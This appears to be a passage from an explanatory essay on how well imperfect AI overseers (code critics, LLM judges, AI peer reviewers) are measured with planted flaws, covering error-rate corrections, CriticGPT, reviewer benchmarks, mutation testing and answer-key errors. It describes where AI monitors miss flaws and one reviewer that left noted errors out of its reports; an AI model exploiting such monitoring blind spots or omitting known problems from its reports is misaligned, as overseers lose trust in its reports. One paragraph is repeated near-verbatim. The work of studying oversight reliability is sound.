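Sometimes people want to know what share of a large body of work is flawed, and have only an imperfect overseer to count the flaws. In the table above, the finder raised alarms on 5.85% of modules when only 1% were flawed. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. If *x* is the true share of flawed items, the share that triggers an alarm is

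*a* = *dx* + *f*(1 − *x*),

because alarms come from flawed items that the overseer catches and sound ones that it gets wrong. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

With the finder's figures, *x* = (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 1%. The formula gives the share of modules that are flawed but doesn't identify which ones. It also requires *d* to be greater than *f*, so the overseer must be better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

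When flaws are rare, the estimated share of flawed modules depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, *f*. If the engineer had measured *f* as 4% instead of 5%, she would have estimated that 2.2% of modules were flawed. If she had measured 6%, the estimate would have been below zero. To measure a 5% rate to within one percentage point, she would need about 1,800 sound test items.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to AI judges, measuring the judges' error rates on items that people had already labelled. They simulated a judge that detected 70% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 10% of correct ones, with 1,000 answers to evaluate and 200 labelled ones for calibration. Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about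 95% of the time.

The correction also worked on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. None of the seven judges examined there was accurate enough to improve on estimating the result directly from the human labels, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The method allows the share of flawed items to differ between the test and the live work, so the engineer may use a test with flaws planted in half the modules to correct a count from live work in which 1% are flawed. But Lee and colleagues have to assume that the judge is as likely to raise an alarm on a flawed item in the test as in live work, and likewise for sound items. That assumption includes premises 2, 3 and 4, because easier planted flaws, different behaviour on tests or harder live tasks would each change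 the alarm rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts with shared error rates can make a comparison between models much less accurate. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam set that Bowman and colleagues used. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used one set of error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind.

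The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in Gemma's work (*d* − *f* = 0.09) than in Qwen's (*d* − *f* = 0.38). The formula divides by *d* − *f*, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the rates. An engineer would run the same risk if she tested the finder on one model's code and then relied on that score for another model's code.

Another method Fiedler tried put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. It requires people to label some of each model's own answers, so it doesn't work for live tasks that nobody can judge.

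Recent studies report other problems in practice:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes using GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers calibrated it on 164 pairs and assumed that its error rates stayed the same across the rest. It made 3 false alarms on 94 dissimilar pairs, a result compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%.
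- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the researchers had only three labelled examples of recommendations from outside a film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero.
- In a batch of work described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the AI judge raised no alarms at all, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With *a* equal to zero, the formula cannot give a positive answer, whatever the error rates.

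### A key made from a judge's verdicts

All of these methods need items with known answers. Where people can't supply the answers, a tester might use a strong AI model's verdicts instead. Rhodes (2026) tried this in *Not Self-Decidable* and explained why it failed.

Rhodes studied systems that check whether AI agents follow regulations. A short program can settle some conditions, such as whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months. Others, such as whether a disclosure is adequate, need judgement. The system has to tell them apart, because a program that appears to settle a question of judgement will certify compliance that nobody has assessed. Rhodes's gate worked as follows:

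1. The system wrote a check, meaning a short program, for each condition.
2. It ran the check on cases that it had not used to write it, and compared the results with the verdicts of an AI reference judge.
3. It admitted the condition for automatic checking if the check and the judge agreed often enough. In the strictest version, they had to agree every time.

The strictest gate admitted 43 of 173 conditions from the EU's AI Act. According to Rhodes's labels, a program could settle 34 of the 43, or 79%. But for 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so a check could agree perfectly by always returning that verdict. A program could settle all 16 of these. It could settle 67% of the other 27, compared with 62% of all the conditions on which the judge's verdict varied. With so few conditions, the gate may have done no better than picking at random.

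Agreement did carry over to new cases. When Rhodes grouped the checks by how often they had agreed with the judge, agreement on held-out cases rose steadily from 29.6% in the lowest group to 76.7% in the highest. The share of conditions that a program could settle went 55.6%, 75.0%, 62.8%, 62.3% and 79.1%, which Rhodes reads as no trend. The last figure is the highest, but it belongs to the 43 admitted conditions and owes much to the 16 with constant verdicts. (Rhodes counts four groups but lists five shares, so the two series don't line up exactly.)

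In terms of the four premises, the answer key was wrong for Rhodes's purpose. It correctly recorded what the judge would decide, and a check's score on it was a good guide to how often the check would agree with the judge in future. But Rhodes wanted to know whether a condition needed judgement. A program can imitate a judge's verdicts even on a condition that needs judgement, so a stricter threshold only selects programs that imitate the judge more closely.

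Asking the same model repeatedly did no better. Rhodes had a model read the facts for each check five times, hoping its answers would vary more on questions of judgement. But the model usually made the same judgement every time, so on the 20 conditions in this trial, consistency separated questions of judgement from the others no better than chance.

Rewording the record did not expose every question of judgement, so Rhodes built another test, in which a model read the facts for each check five times. Rhodes hoped the model's answers would vary more on questions of judgement. The trial covered 20 conditions, 13 of which a program could settle. Consistency distinguished these 13 from the questions of judgement no better than chance, because the model usually made the same judgement every time.

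Rhodes's own answer key has a similar weakness. An AI model used the text of the rules to label which conditions in the AI Act a program could settle. Rhodes later used a person's labels for 53 financial rules to repeat the part of the study on how often models disagree about such conditions, but did not repeat the gate experiment with a person's labels.

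## Do overseers that catch planted flaws also catch real ones?

The engineer can use the finder's 95% score on planted flaws to predict how it will do on next month's code only if natural flaws are about as easy to catch. To test this directly, she also has to give the finder natural flaws. She can get some from crash reports and old reviews, but somebody or something has already caught those. She can't include the flaws everyone missed, which worry her most, so any direct comparison is limited to natural flaws that have already proved catchable.

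### CriticGPT's two sets of bugs

OpenAI ran one of the few direct comparisons in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. The model is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used two sets of bugs, nearly all in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors made the first set by hand:

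1. They took a programming question and ChatGPT's answer to it.
2. They edited the answer to introduce a subtle bug. One answer created a list of separate empty lists. The contractor changed it so that every entry pointed to the same list, and editing one entry would change them all.
3. They explained the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. This explanation served as the answer key.
4. They asked an AI critic for three reviews and kept the bug if at least one review missed it. Otherwise they were supposed to try a trickier bug, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly.

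The second set contained natural bugs from ChatGPT's ordinary training data. A human rater had given each buggy answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem in it.

The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. Much of the difference in difficulty is probably due to selection, because the contractors threw out bugs that the critic caught every time, while a person had already caught every bug in the natural set. On this evidence, a score on the inserted bugs would understate how well a critic does on natural ones. But the comparison leaves out natural bugs that raters overlooked, which may be harder than anything the contractors invented.

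Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also reviewed code without help, taking about 50 minutes per review. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews of these bugs to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time. These percentages measure preference rather than detection, but CriticGPT's lead over the contractors was clearly smaller on natural bugs.

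One pair of critics ranked differently on inserted and natural bugs. An intermediate version of CriticGPT missed fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but its reviews could be less complete on natural bugs. This version lacked the search step that the final version used to choose its reviews. McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It also made fewer claims overall, and its training had used less computing power than ChatGPT's.

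Training on planted bugs did help this critic with natural ones. It did better on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of computing power, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both sets. But an engineer who chose between this critic and the full ChatGPT by their scores on planted bugs could have picked the one that gave less complete reviews of natural bugs.

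McAleese and colleagues also looked into a worry raised at Leike's talk, that an overseer might detect the edit instead of the flaw. They trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, and small models did poorly at this, so the edits had left no obvious trace. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time, so they were evidently detecting something other than the signs of editing that the classifier had learned.

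Two smaller experiments used natural flaws from outside the set of bugs people had already caught. In the first, the intermediate version of CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors rechecked the answer using its review, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a review, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. So the critic was probably finding natural flaws that people had missed, although the contractors may have accepted some false claims because they sounded convincing. The experiment did not measure how many flaws the critic missed.

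The second experiment used pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems. One solution in each pair passed the problem's tests, and the other failed them because of a naturally occurring bug. Contractors had to say which solution was correct, as judged by the tests, and reviews from an early critic did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had too little computing power for problems this hard, since ChatGPT itself had needed many attempts to solve them. Success on inserted bugs had not carried over to natural bugs in much harder code.

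### Planted errors in scientific papers

Most recent tests of this kind use research papers, because conferences and journals have started to use AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of systems, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The errors were of four types: misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics and general issues, which ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicts the paper.

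Each type of error had three grades of severity. In mathematics, for example, a subtle error might flip the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one might add a mass to a quantity that has no units. AI models proposed the edits, and a program checked that each edit changed the text in exactly one place and that the paper still compiled. Every paper had three altered copies, each with one error of every type, and a clean copy for measuring false alarms.

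Twelve reviewer systems read the papers. They included general models from three companies, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, and Skepthical, a system that the researchers had built themselves. Some ran with a one-sentence request for a referee report and others with almost 6,000 words of instructions. The percentages of planted errors that six of them detected in the astrophysics papers were:

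| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 8.9 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
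| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

The overall figures for the better systems have a margin of error of about six percentage points. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions had the best result on the machine-learning papers, at 81.1%. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on reviews from machine-learning conferences, detected only 1.7% on the same papers.

The two Claude Code rows use the same model and tools, so the instructions alone account for the 32-point gap. A 471-word version of the instructions produced 24 of those points. It contained little more than directions to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, the areas where the researchers had planted errors. Reviewers given these instructions should also catch natural errors in those areas more often. But the instructions may not help with other types of error, such as a missing control group, and the benchmark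 contains none of those.

Zubeldia and colleagues considered whether Skepthical had a similar advantage, since it has a separate module for each of the four types. They traced its astrophysics detections and found that the mathematics module had identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors in Skepthical's reviews. Models that read the whole paper found most of the others.

Severity had a less regular effect. The next table shows the average detection rate at each severity grade, excluding systems that detected almost nothing.

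| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7 | 13.1 | 24.3 | 21.5 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Numbers | 53.6 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.3 | 40.4 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| General | 53.5 | 41.0 | 69.3 | 71.1 | 45.2 | 80.7 |

Reviewers found "subtle" general errors more often than "clear" ones. The subtle ones were typos and similar slips, which matter little but are easy to spot. The clear ones included missing evidence, which a reviewer notices only by looking for it elsewhere in the paper. A tester who grades flaws by how much they matter can't assume that the grades also reflect how hard the flaws are to find.

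### What the mix of flaws does to a score

An overall detection rate is an average over types of flaw, so it depends on how common each type is. If a share *wᵢ* of all flaws is of type *i*, and the overseer detects a share *dᵢ* of them, its overall rate is

*D* = Σ *wᵢdᵢ*.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted nearly equal numbers of each error type, and on the astrophysics papers Skepthical beat Claude Code by about ten percentage points. If 70% of natural errors were misreported citations and the other types made up 10% each, then at the rates in the first table Skepthical would catch 56% of the errors and Claude Code 41%. If 70% were inconsistent numbers instead, Skepthical would catch 76% and Claude Code 79%. This change in the mix nearly doubles Claude Code's overall rate and reverses the order of the two systems, even though each system's rate for each error type stays the same.

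The right weights are unknown, and Zubeldia and colleagues caution that their categories may not reflect the errors that occur naturally in papers. Even the right weights would help only if planted errors of each type were as easy to catch as natural ones, and the citation errors give a reason to doubt this. A reviewer could catch 14 of the 45 citation errors planted in machine-learning papers from general knowledge of the field, for instance because the paper credited a famous method to the wrong source. In astrophysics, a reviewer could catch only 4 of 45 this way. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of citation errors in machine learning and 18% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the gap partly to these easier errors and partly to the models' better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. Different AI models planted the errors in the two fields, which may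 also have contributed.

The clean copies offer a glimpse of natural flaws. On the 15 clean astrophysics papers, Skepthical raised 106 objections, and the judges rejected only 2.8% of them, or three, as clearly false. They accepted the others as real problems or could not decide. All but the two weakest systems had fewer than 9% of their objections rejected on these papers. Objections about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems. (These percentages are shares of the objections, not of the sound papers, so they are not false-alarm rates in the sense used earlier.)

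So reviewers do find natural flaws, or at least points that the judges would not dismiss. But nobody knows how many natural flaws the clean papers contain, so the reviewers' detection rate for natural flaws is unknown. The error-seeding formula could estimate this rate only by assuming that reviewers catch natural and planted flaws equally often.

### Flaws made harder, and flaws made of nothing

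Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, describes how much a score can depend on the tester's effort. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, working from a list of 62 types. His first set was so basic that the AI models quickly reached the top of the scale, so he made harder errors, partly by deleting text. In one paper he removed a statistical step that the analysis required, and in another he removed the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated.

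On the final set, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. A tester who had stopped at the first set would have reported that AI reviewers catch nearly everything. Both sets are legitimate collections of planted flaws, and a tester cannot tell from psychology papers themselves which set is closer to the flaws that occur naturally.

Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven that they all missed were deletions. One paper had lost its statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure, so readers could no longer rule out that the researchers had picked the results they liked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but no system did. Missing text is harder to notice than a mistake on the page because the reviewer has to expect it to be there. If natural flaws are often omissions, scores on altered numbers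 and formulas will overstate how well the systems catch natural flaws.

Litvak did not measure false alarms and had not checked all 100 errors by hand. He also distinguishes two ways in which his errors could differ from natural ones: individual errors might be unlike those researchers make, or the mix of types might be wrong. He considered correcting the mix by counting the natural errors of each type that AI reviewers find and scaling up each count. If reviewers catch 10% of some type, there are presumably ten times as many as they report. But the correction fails for a type that no system catches, because the count to scale up is zero.

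Litvak took some encouragement from *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields and, by his account, had a best detection rate of 71.6%, almost the same as his. But the errors he planted were quite different. They included deletions and problems of study design, while the other set included flipped signs and altered subscripts that a reader can catch within a single equation. Two testers can get similar scores because each makes flaws hard enough to separate the systems but not so hard that they all fail, so the agreement is weak evidence of how often the systems catch natural errors.

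Other planted errors have produced far lower scores. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, had an AI model break the link between a paper's results and its claims. The model might change "outperforms text-only baselines" to "outperforms all existing models", or shrink a result while leaving the conclusion unchanged. As a control, the model made harmless edits to other copies, such as switching between British and American spelling. They then compared reviews of the original and altered papers. They expected reviews of the flawed versions to be more critical on average, but the flaws had no significant effect.

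That measure does not record whether a review mentioned the particular flaw. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, checked this for 115 of the altered papers and seven review systems. Their own system, ProReviewer, mentioned the flaw in 27% of cases, the best of the others in 21% and the worst in 2%. Some of ProReviewer's misses were errors it had recorded in its notes but left out of the review, so a person relying on the review would not learn of them from it.

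Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports similarly low detection rates for 145 errors in 55 conference submissions. Two open-weight models caught 12.1% of the errors on average, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to check claims against the results. Without that instruction, and without seeing the figures, one model caught 36% of numbers that contradicted the results and the other caught 1%. Neither ever caught a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising.

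These low rates may partly reflect the models that Fang and colleagues and Alharbi tested, which were smaller or older. A stronger reviewer would probably do better. No system was run on all the tests, so we can't fully separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the flaws, and the rates don't prove that logical errors are harder to catch than the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark.

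Many planted errors may be easier for any reviewer to catch than natural ones because they contradict the rest of the paper. When a tester changes "14 dwarf galaxies" to "140" in an abstract, the rest of the paper still has 14, so a reviewer can catch the error by comparing the two numbers without knowing any astronomy. Alharbi left such contradicting evidence in each paper to make sure the error was detectable. But a researcher who believes in a wrong formula will use it throughout, so the error won't contradict anything else in the paper.

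*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) recommends planting errors of this kind. For example, a tester could apply a formula outside the conditions where it holds and have an AI agent carry the consequences through the manuscript. The proposal adds that someone must then verify that the result is an error and not an acceptable variation. A contradiction within the manuscript makes the answer key easy to defend, but it also gives the overseer an easy way to find the flaw. Without the contradiction, the flaw looks more like a natural one, but the key depends more on expert judgement.

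### Mutants and real faults

Software engineers have studied the same question for longer, using test suites, which are collections of checks that developers run on a program. To measure how good a suite is, they plant mutants, small automatic changes such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and count how many make a check fail. The engineer's change at line 212 is a mutant. The suite corresponds to the overseer, and researchers can compare how well it detects mutants with how well it detects faults that developers later found and repaired.

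*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that test suites detected mutants, which are small changes made mechanically by a program, about as often as real faults, although the real faults all came from one program. Faults that people had planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones. The CriticGPT study points the same way. People who set out to plant a good flaw tend to plant a subtle one, whereas mutants are generated without that aim.

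Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran a larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, on 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the program each suite ran. For 73% of the real faults, a suite that exposed the fault also caught more of the common kinds of mutant than a suite that missed it. But 17% of the faults had no counterpart among the mutants. Most of these required developers to change the algorithm or delete code, which no small automatic change imitates.

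Later work weakened the result. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that larger test suites catch more mutants and more real faults. When they compared suites of the same size, the correlation between the two was weak. Suites with very high mutation scores still detected significantly more real faults than the rest.

A correlation also isn't enough for the engineer to predict what share of natural flaws a finder will catch. It helps her choose between finders, because the one that scores better on planted flaws is probably better on natural ones. But if every finder caught natural flaws exactly half as often as planted ones, the correlation would be perfect, and a finder that caught 95% of planted flaws would catch only 47.5% of natural ones.

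In at least one case the gap was much wider than that. Fuzzers are programs that look for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs but none of the 50 known natural bugs in the same programs, probably because the planted bugs lay close to the parts of the program that ordinary inputs reach, while the natural ones lay deeper.

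Planted bugs can thus resemble natural ones for one kind of overseer and not for another. A fuzzer has to reach a bug by running the program, so the bug's position matters a lot. For a model that reads the source code, position may matter less than whether the bug looks odd on the page. So evidence that mutants are good substitutes for real bugs when developers evaluate test suites can't be assumed to apply to AI overseers. Developers can also train an AI overseer on planted flaws, whereas a test suite doesn't adapt to mutants unless somebody rewrites it. After such training, the intermediate version of CriticGPT became worse at covering what its training flaws left out.

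### Calibrating with a substitute signal

Physicists had a dispute of the same form in the 1970s. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves using large aluminium bars, which the waves would cause to vibrate very slightly. Other physicists built their own detectors and detected none. The sociologist Harry Collins, who followed the dispute, called this difficulty the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). Physicists needed a good detector to know whether waves were reaching the Earth, but they couldn't tell whether a detector was good without knowing whether its answer was right.

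Weber's critics calibrated the bars by giving them electrostatic pulses of known strength and checking whether the detectors registered them, much as the engineer checks whether the finder reports line 212. The critics' method of analysing the data differed from Weber's and was better at picking out the pulses. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses, and that his own method was better suited to finding that shape. Collins concluded that calibration assumes the substitute signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real one. Anyone who rejects this assumption can accept the calibration results and still deny that they apply to the real signal.

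In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's case was unusual. When physicists test a spectrometer on the known colours of light that hydrogen emits, and then use it on an unknown source, nobody seriously doubts that both kinds of light affect the instrument in the same way. Even in Weber's case, the critics had evidence besides the pulses, because they also ran Weber's method on their own data. His method should have revealed any real waves that their preferred method had missed, and it found none.

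Franklin added that Weber's work had faults unrelated to calibration. Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another laboratory's when the two sets of recordings were about four hours apart, and an error in a computer program had produced some of his other coincidences. Collins still maintained that Weber could have contested each point, and that the physics community had to decide how much weight to give them.

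Collins is right that a score on planted flaws can't by itself show that an overseer catches real ones. In both the ordering of the CriticGPT versions and the fuzzers' failure, planted flaws differed from real ones and the score didn't reveal the difference. But his argument is weaker for ordinary code than for gravitational waves, because companies have records of thousands of natural bugs, while nobody had ever observed a gravitational wave. The engineer can compare planted bugs with the recorded ones, or test the finder on the recorded ones directly, which puts her closer to the physicist with the hydrogen lamp. She has no such records for flaws that no person or existing tool has ever caught, so for those she is in Weber's position.

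Franklin's other two replies suggest checks that don't require planted flaws to resemble natural ones. The engineer can take a second finder that scored lower on planted flaws and run it on the same live code. If it reports bugs that the first finder missed, and she confirms them by making the code fail, she learns that the scores on planted flaws were misleading. She learns less than Weber's critics did if the second finder reports nothing new, because the two finders may share a blind spot.

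She can also look at how the finder works. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, Claude Code could download the papers that a manuscript cited, but the records of its runs show no case of it doing so. If it flags no problem with a citation, that is therefore only weak evidence that the citation is accurate, even if it scored well on planted citation errors.

Modern gravitational-wave observatories answer Collins's objection differently. They test their detectors and software with artificial signals based on general relativity, which predicts the signal that two merging black holes should produce. This gives physicists a reason to expect the artificial signals to resemble real ones before they have seen a real one. Nobody has a comparable theory of the mistakes an AI system will make. Testers have to model planted flaws on mistakes people caught in earlier systems, and the next system may make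 different ones.

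## Who checks the answer key?

The engineer planted the flaws herself, so her first premise, that her answer key is right, seems the safest of the four. It is less safe for the many testers who need hundreds of items and have an AI model write them, because someone has to check that the model wrote what the tester asked for. Many overseers also reply in sentences instead of line numbers, so someone has to decide whether those sentences describe the planted flaw. If another AI model does either job, the tester has to trust that model too, and the regress starts again inside the test.

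### A key that nobody had read

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) reports that its own answer key was broken. Ballı wanted to measure the biases of AI judges in Turkish and English. For each item, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The English items came from an existing benchmark, HaluEval. For the Turkish items, Ballı gave a DeepSeek model short Wikipedia passages and asked it for one answer that was faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. Ballı built the Turkish key on the assumption that the model had done this.

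One of the three judges, a model called GLM, picked the correct answer in about 64% of the Turkish items and 96% of the English ones. This 32-point gap suggested that GLM was a much worse judge in Turkish. Ballı investigated it in several sensible ways:

- **More items.** The effect had first appeared with 50 items, where GLM scored 54%. With 500 items it scored 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 68%.
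- **An explanation.** Technical reports on GLM models suggested that they had seen little text in languages other than Chinese and English. DeepSeek's wrong answers were also very short, which Ballı expected to cause the most trouble for the judge with the weakest Turkish. The three judges' scores fell in the order this predicted.
- **A controlled experiment.** Ballı had a Gemini model write the Turkish answers instead, and kept the judges and the task the same. GLM scored 100% on Gemini's items and 61% on DeepSeek's. Ballı took this as evidence of an interaction between the model that wrote the items and the model that judged them.

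Then Ballı read the items. Of DeepSeek's "wrong" answers, 81% were the first words of a polite opening such as "Of course", 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. None was a usable wrong answer. Ballı's program had limited both the judges' verdicts and DeepSeek's answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B" but not for a model to write an answer. Gemini's answers went through separate code without this limit.

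After Ballı fixed the limit, 98.8% of DeepSeek's wrong answers were usable, and GLM scored 100% on 80 items. (For a related measure of GLM's accuracy on the broken items, the paper gives both 84.5% and 64.2% without explaining the difference. After the repair it was 99%.)

The earlier checks couldn't have exposed the fault, because they all examined the judges' verdicts and assumed the items were sound. A larger sample only gave Ballı a more precise measurement of how GLM handles broken items. The controlled experiment correctly traced the effect to DeepSeek's items but didn't show why they were different.

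The fault also distorted a real effect. Ballı measured whether judges prefer an answer with a bullet point in front of it to the same answer without one. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answers were one or two words long, and 81% of the time when they were 16 words or longer. This kind of error would be harder to notice, because fixing the items changes the result without making it disappear.

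Ballı's key recorded what a model had been told to do, whereas the engineer's key records what she did to a file. To show why this difference matters, Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and used a script to change the first number in each, but deliberately made it skip some at random. The script left 20 sentences unchanged, and a simple comparison with the originals identified all 20 without an AI model or a human reader.

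A string comparison could easily catch this fault, and Ballı tested only one such fault. The comparison shows that a sentence has changed, but not that it has become false. If a script changes "about 1,000 people" to "about 1,001 people", the sentence passes the comparison but may still be true.

### Wrong keys in respected benchmarks

Ballı worked alone on new material, but audits in 2026 also found serious problems in the answer keys of three of the best-known established benchmarks. These benchmarks test whether models can solve problems rather than oversee other models, but they need answer keys for the same reason.

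| Benchmark | Share with flaws | What the percentage covers |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 42% | All 350 original problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 59.4% | The 138 problems OpenAI audited, out of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 30% | The 731 tasks in the public part |

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and other experts reviewed. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Among the 50 hardest problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7. The answer key was not necessarily wrong for all 147, because some of the errors may have been in the questions.

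Epoch AI had earlier arranged second reviews of a random sample of problems, and the reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20. If they were looking for the same kinds of error in comparable problems, they caught only about an eighth of those errors.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. Hidden tests check the model's repair, so they are the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the true share could be higher.

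Some of the flawed tests required details that weren't in the bug report. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that weren't in the report. When OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed every problem to remove flaws like these.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. NeuronFeed reports that this estimate covers the 731 public tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation and that the flawed tasks included overly strict and vague ones.

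OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified could find only some kinds of error, because it examined only problems that a model had failed. If a test is too lenient and accepts a bad repair, the model passes and nobody has a reason to look at the problem. An engineer who rechecks her answer key only where it disagrees with the finder also misses errors, because she never sees the cases where both made the same mistake. Every error she does find raises the finder's score.

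### The ceiling that key errors impose

Even a small share of wrong entries limits what a test can show about a very good overseer. Suppose the overseer gives yes-or-no verdicts. Let *r* be its accuracy, meaning the share of its verdicts that are actually right, and *e* the share of wrong entries in the key. The overseer agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong, since there are only two possible verdicts. If their errors are independent, the share of items on which they agree is

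*A* = *r*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *r*)*e*.

A perfect overseer has *r* = 1, so it scores 1 − *e*. If 5% of the key is wrong, the perfect overseer appears to make a mistake on one item in twenty. The table gives the scores, in per cent, for several combinations:

| Overseer's true accuracy | 1% of key wrong | 5% of key wrong | 10% of key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| 99 | 98.0 | 94.1 | 89.2 |
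| 95 | 94.1 | 90.5 | 86.0 |
| 90 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 82.0 |

An overseer that is 95% accurate makes five times as many mistakes as one that is 99% accurate. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, they score 90.5% and 94.1%, so the weaker one appears to make only 1.6 times as many mistakes. The tester needs about three times as many items to tell the two apart as with a perfect key. A score of 94.1% could also come from a 95% accurate overseer and a key with 1% of its entries wrong.

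If the tester knows *e*, she can solve for the true accuracy:

*r* = (*A* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

This is the same correction as for an imperfect judge, applied to the answer key. The result is very sensitive to *e* when the overseer is good. If the score is 94.1%, an *e* of 5% gives a true accuracy of 99%, an *e* of 3% gives 97%, and an *e* of 7% gives an impossible 101%.

The problem grows as people demand a lower miss rate from the overseer. If one planted flaw in a thousand is actually harmless, an overseer that catches every real flaw will still appear to miss about 30 of the 30,000 planted flaws needed to bound its miss rate at 0.01%. The engineer can't establish a miss rate far below the error rate of her answer key, however many items she adds.

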